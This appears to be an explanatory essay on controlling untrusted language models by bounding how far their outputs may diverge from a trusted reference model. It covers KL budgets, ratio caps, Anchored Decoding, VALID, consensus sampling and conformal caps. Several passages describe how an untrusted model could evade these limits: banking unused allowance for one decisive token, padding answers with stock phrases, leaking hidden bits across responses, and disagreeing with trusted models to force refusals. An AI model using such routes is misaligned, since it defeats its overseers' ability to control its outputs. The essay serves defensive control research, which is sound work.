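An overseer who can only send queries cannot control the random numbers. Christ and colleagues describe an expensive alternative that removes any undetectable watermark. The overseer keeps only the first token of each response, asks the model to continue from the text so far, and repeats. If a key noticeably changed the probabilities of the next token, the overseer could detect this by requesting the same token many times. An undetectable watermark therefore has almost no effect on any single token drawn this way, and text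 assembled from such tokens follows the unmarked model's distribution almost exactly. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, this would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token response from $0.48 to about $960. The method assumes that the model keeps no memory between queries, and it does not remove preferences already in the model's ordinary next-token probabilities.

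## Holding a model to a budget while it generates

An overseer who runs both models and controls the sampling can limit their divergence at every token instead of estimating it afterwards. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a 2024 forum post, describes the basic scheme. For each token, the untrusted model and a harmless one are given the same text, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token. The sampling software mixes the two sets of probabilities, giving the untrusted model as much weight as it can while keeping the mix within a set KL divergence of the harmless model. It then draws the token from the mix.

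Suppose the reference is evenly split between MongoDB and PostgreSQL, and the untrusted model always picks MongoDB, which is a divergence of 0.69 nats. If the limit for this token is 0.1 nats, the mix picks MongoDB 72% of the time. If the limit is 0.7 nats, the untrusted model's choice is used unchanged.

The limit holds by construction, so the overseer doesn't need samples to establish it. It also covers selection guided by a secret, because it applies to the model's probabilities after the model has used the secret.

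According to the post, the guarantee is weak because the worst-case probability of a catastrophe grows in proportion to the allowed divergence, while the benefit may grow more slowly. If usefulness is normally distributed under the reference, for example, doubling a large budget roughly doubles the highest possible chance of a rare disaster but raises the possible gain in usefulness by only 41%.

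The author tested the idea on a toy problem with two small models. One learned to predict the next token of an artificial sequence, and the other learned by reinforcement learning to earn a reward between 0 and 5. The author then calculated the highest reward possible at each level of divergence from the predictor. As the allowed divergence grew, this reward levelled off well below what the second model earned, because the predictor gave high probability to answers that earned little. With an untrained model as the reference, the reward approached the second model's level, although the trained predictor allowed higher rewards at small divergences. A confident reference that is wrong about the task can therefore reduce usefulness more than an untrained one, but an untrained model doesn't show how a trusted source behaves.

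A commenter objects to KL budgets because, as described earlier, 27.6 nats are enough for the harmful model to always commit an act that the safe one would commit once in a trillion times. The commenter suggests allowing only the safe model's most likely actions, up to a combined probability of 98%. This works when a few harmless actions make up nearly all of the probability, but not when the probability is spread thinly. If a harmful program is one of 1,000 equally likely ones, the rule keeps 980 of them, probably including the harmful one. Applied to single tokens, the rule also allows any harmful text whose tokens are all fairly likely in context.

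### Caps on each token

Likelihood ratios multiply across tokens, so a cap on each token's ratio can allow a very large ratio over a long output, even though the cap looks much stricter than a KL limit. Over 1,000 tokens, a cap of 1.01 allows a ratio of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and a cap of 1.1 allows about 10^41. To hold the whole output to a ratio of 2, the cap on each token would have to be 1.0007.

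Suppose that at each token the reference has a 1% chance of starting a comment that warns about a security hole. It then omits the warning from only one in 23,000 programs of 1,000 tokens. A model under a cap of 1.01 can raise the chance of not starting the warning from 99% to 99.99% at every token, which would omit the warning from 90% of such programs.

The same cap lets a model improve very little on the reference at any single token. If the reference gives a correct and an incorrect function name a 50% chance each, the capped model can choose the correct one at most 50.5% of the time. A strong model may need to depart far from the reference at a few tokens and not at all elsewhere, which is a reason to set one budget for the whole output.

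### A budget for the whole output

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, built such a system to stop language models from reciting copyrighted books. Their "risky" model is a strong one whose training data may include protected text. Their "safe" model, which serves as the reference, learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the total budget by the maximum number of tokens to get a basic rate.
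2. Before writing, find the five prompt tokens with the largest log ratios between the risky and the safe model, and deduct the average of those ratios from the budget. The opening of a famous novel leads to a large deduction, because the risky model predicts its words far better.
3. At each token, multiply the rate by the number of tokens so far, including this one. Subtract the deduction and everything spent already. What remains is the allowance for this token, or zero if the result is negative.
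4. Mix the two models' probabilities up to that allowance, draw a token, and add the divergence of the mix to the amount spent.

With P and Q for the next-token probabilities of the risky and the safe model, the mix is proportional to

P^w × Q^(1−w)

The software picks the largest weight w, up to 1, that the allowance permits. He et al. prove that no other distribution within the allowance is closer to the risky model in KL divergence. Since the divergences at each token add up, the whole output stays within the budget for any prompt. The token-by-token rule may still be less useful than the best possible method with the same total budget, which would take far too long to compute.

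He et al. tested six pairs of models. The risky models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, and the safe ones had 1.8 billion or 7 billion parameters. The models continued passages from 16 copyrighted novels, and six measures of overlap showed how much they copied. The researchers looked for settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and the safe model. With Llama 3.1 70B and the smaller safe model, 53% of the claims in biographies generated with the best of these settings were supported, compared with 9% for the safe model alone and 44% for the best rival method. Fluency was 4.02 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the safe model. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone.

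Mixing token by token requires both models to split text into tokens the same way. Only one of the six pairs did, and the team had trained that pair's safe model for the purpose. For the other five, the software converted both models' predictions into probabilities for the next byte.

These are good results for copying, but the formal guarantee contributed little to them. The budgets ranged from 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 nats in total. It takes 13.8 nats to make a one-in-a-million event certain, so even the smallest budget rules out very little. The method works because reciting a passage uses many nats. If the safe model gives each token a probability of one in 20, reciting 100 tokens uses 300 nats. Always picking MongoDB uses 0.69 nats, so a budget that stops a model from reciting a page may not affect its choice of database.

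The budget can also prevent the risky model from using legitimate skills. He et al. acknowledge that a large divergence may occur because the risky model has learned a rare fact that the safe one hasn't. They expect a stronger safe model to reduce this problem.

They also tested a version that limits the largest likelihood ratio instead of the average log ratio. For each token, the cap is the safe model's probability times e to the power of the allowance. The software lowers any of the risky model's probabilities that exceed their caps, then scales up the others, never past their caps, until the total is one. For a given reduction in copying, this version was more fluent than the KL version but less factual. Like any ratio cap, it gives a much stronger guarantee than a KL budget of the same size. If an event has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the safe model, a ratio budget of 20 nats keeps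 its probability below 0.05%, while a KL budget of 20 nats allows up to 74%.

### Saving the budget for one choice

In *Anchored Decoding*, unused allowance carries over to later tokens, which an untrusted model could exploit to force one decision. Suppose the basic rate is 0.1 nats per token. If the model copies the reference for six tokens, it has 0.7 nats at the seventh, enough to pick MongoDB every time. If it copies the reference for 138 tokens, it can then write, with certainty, a token that the reference would write there one time in a million. The deduction for suspicious prompts would not prevent this, since a model that matches the reference's probabilities on the prompt has no large log ratios there.

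Without the carry-over, a limit of 0.1 nats would cap that one-in-a-million token's probability at about 1.2%. This protects the overseer only if the harm must happen at one particular token. If the model can start it at any of 200 tokens, it can try at each one and succeed in 91% of outputs. Carry-over also makes the method more useful. When He and colleagues removed it, or let the risky model use the budget freely until it ran out, the tradeoff between copying and usefulness got worse.

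An overseer could let unused allowance expire. If the model gained 0.1 nats per token and unused allowance expired after 20 tokens, it would never have more than 2 nats at once, and it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million token to at most 18%. But saved allowance sometimes has a legitimate use. A skilled model may write routine code that any model would write and then need one unusual idea.

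A model often doesn't need to save up its budget within an output, because each new output comes with a fresh one. It can behave exactly like the reference on 999 tasks and use 20 nats on the thousandth. A shared budget for the whole series allows an even larger departure on one output, unless the overseer also limits each output. At an average of 0.1 nats per output, 1,000 outputs share 100 nats, and the model could use them all on one program.

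A strict limit on every output would stop this, but it would have to be very small. By the earlier bounds, keeping the probability of a one-in-a-million event below 1% takes a limit of about 0.08 nats for the whole output. Innocent differences between separately trained models can use that up within the first token or two. The mix then has to follow the reference, so the overseer gets almost nothing from the stronger model.

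He and colleagues did not test any of these strategies. Their risky models copied because they had memorised the books, and nothing in the experiments gave a model a reason to save its allowance.

### Rejecting finished outputs

A system can also let the strong model write a complete answer and then decide whether to release it. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of this kind called VALID, meant to keep a chatbot on its topic, for instance to stop a medical assistant from giving tax advice. The reference is a small "guide" model trained only on text about the right topic. The guide is given the answer but not the user's prompt, so a cleverly worded prompt cannot influence it directly.

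The strong model writes an answer y of N tokens. The software computes the base-2 logarithm of the strong model's probability for y divided by the guide's probability, G(y). If the result is at most k bits per token, the software releases the answer. Otherwise the strong model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines. An answer that passes has a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on each try, so T tries give the guarantee

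probability of releasing y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

This holds for every prompt. The threshold grows with length because log ratios do. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the strong model assigns each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide assigns 0.05 if the text is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. After ten tokens, the ratio is about 1,000 for on-topic text and 10 billion for off-topic text. A fixed threshold would reject both once they were long enough, but any threshold between 1 and 3.3 bits per token separates them at every length.

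The experiments covered Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. For the medical task, the strong model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. In all three areas, when the threshold rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of off-topic texts were guaranteed a probability below one in 10 billion. Stricter guarantees lowered the score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. The strong model alone scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when no off-topic text in the test set could have a probability above one in 100,000, and to 47.7% when the limit was one in 10 billion.

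These probabilities apply to individual texts. If a forbidden answer has 10 billion wordings, a limit of one in 10 billion on each wording still allows the system to give that answer every time. Emde and colleagues note that a limit on the whole set would require adding up far too many texts, so they certify the worst text in a finite sample.

A model that selects on purpose has even more freedom. On the medical task, the threshold that best separated the two kinds of text was 5.35 bits per token, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 10^80 for a 50-token answer. The method works only because the guide gives each off-topic text such a low probability that the ratio exceeds even this limit. A plan with MongoDB and a plan with PostgreSQL, however, are both on topic. If the guide gives them equal probability, always choosing one adds only one bit to the log ratio, and the software will almost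 never detect it. Emde and colleagues say that the guide may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can block a model's output but probably cannot align the model.

Here too, a model can easily build up unused allowance, because the software checks only the total. Whenever the guide gives a token the same probability as the strong model does, 5.35 bits go unused. Four such tokens leave enough room for one that the guide would write one time in a million. A model could therefore pad its answer with stock phrases to make room for a decisive word.

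Emde and colleagues treat the user as the adversary. The user could ask the model to repeat a string to which the guide assigns a high probability and then to answer a forbidden question. They think this would be hard, because the user sees only whether the system released an answer, and the guide has learned nothing about the forbidden subject. The second obstacle does not apply to an untrusted model that works on permitted subjects.

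### Requiring several models to agree

Consensus sampling, introduced in the first section, needs no single trusted reference. The overseer has several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. Kalai's algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and finds the probability that each model gives to that output. It releases the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R failed tries, it declines to answer.

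An output is rarely released if only one model gives it a high probability. For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of releasing one is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. This ratio cap applies separately to each prompt, so a model that behaves well until the decisive task gains no extra allowance for it. Kalai also proves that no other method can improve on both the worst-case risk and the rate of refusals.

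The eight-program task shows how important it is that most of the models are safe. Suppose each trusted model is equally likely to write any of the eight programs, while the untrusted model always writes the same one.

| Models | Tries (R) | Favourite program | Each other program | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted, one untrusted | 1 | 12.5% | 0% | 87.5% |
| One trusted, one untrusted | 8 | 66% | 0% | 34% |
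| Two trusted, one untrusted | 1 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 44% |
| Two trusted, one untrusted | 5 | 22% | 11% | 1.6% |

With one trusted model, the untrusted model can block every program except one of its choice by giving the others a probability of zero, so the overseer receives either that program or nothing. With two trusted models, the chosen program is only about twice as common as each of the others, and the system almost always returns a program.

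The trusted models in this example agree perfectly, but separately trained models do not. Suppose two trusted models each write 1,000 tokens, and at each token one splits its probability evenly between two options while the other splits it 57 to 43. Their *overlap*, which is 1 minus their total variation distance, is only about 3%. An untrusted third model that never agrees with them can then make the system decline on 98.7% of tries. To get an answer in 95% of cases, the overseer has to allow about 230 tries, which raises the limit on risk to 230 times the trusted models' own risk. If the trusted models cause a particular harm once in a million tasks, that limit is still only 0.023%.

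At 0.1 nats per token, a modest difference with an innocent cause, the overlap in a similar example is less than one in 200 billion, so the system would almost never answer. Kalai replies that the overlap may decline less steeply for good language models, because a model tends to continue the punctuation style already in the text, even if it would not have used that style on its own.

Kalai suggests several ways to increase the overlap. Large models could write short hints for a small, trusted model, which would then write the answer. The large models could also check the small model's answers. Or all the models could aim for the same target distribution, such as the small model's outputs restricted to valid ones. That target is the valid-only reference, which has the same problem as before with tasks that the small model hardly ever solves. Kalai reports no experiments with any of these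 methods.

Another approach is to decline less often. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that tosses a coin after the last failed try, then either declines or returns one of the outputs it has just rejected, chosen from those that came closest to acceptance. This weakens the protection. With two trusted models, one untrusted model and a single try, the favourite program appears 27% of the time instead of 12.5%, which is more than the original guarantee permits.

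Even the original version lets some influence build up across responses. Kalai shows that each response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a hidden message, where R is the number of tries. With 230 tries, the limit is nearly 8 bits per response, or about 7,900 bits over 1,000 responses. The method is therefore better at preventing one rare, harmful output than at stopping a slow leak.

### Choosing the cap from data

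All of these methods leave the overseer to choose the limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead sets a ratio cap from data, using conformal methods, which use past examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on new examples below a chosen level. For each candidate cap, the procedure reweights the past examples to reflect how the model would behave under that cap. It then selects the largest cap that keeps the risk within the chosen level.

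This is a sensible way to avoid needless caution when the overseer can recognise the harm and has seen enough cases of it. For rare harms, the data can justify only a small cap. If 10,000 outputs from the reference are all harmless, the overseer can be 95% confident that the reference's rate of harm is below about 3 in 10,000. Under a cap of 100, the untrusted model could still cause harm in up to 3% of tasks. To guarantee less than 1%, the cap must be about 33 or lower, far below what separately trained models need for a long program.

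The reference in *Conformal Policy Control* can be the original safe model or the capped model from the previous round. If it is the previous round's model, the caps multiply, so three rounds with a cap of 10 allow a ratio of up to 1,000 against the original. The method assumes that the tasks in use come from the same distribution as those in the data.

The chosen risk level is an average over tasks. Suppose that on one task in 10,000 the reference has a 3% chance of leaking a password. A cap of 34 lets the untrusted model leak it every time on those tasks, while the average risk is still one in 10,000. An overseer who knows which tasks are that sensitive can set a lower cap for them, but the untrusted model may be better than the overseer at recognising them.
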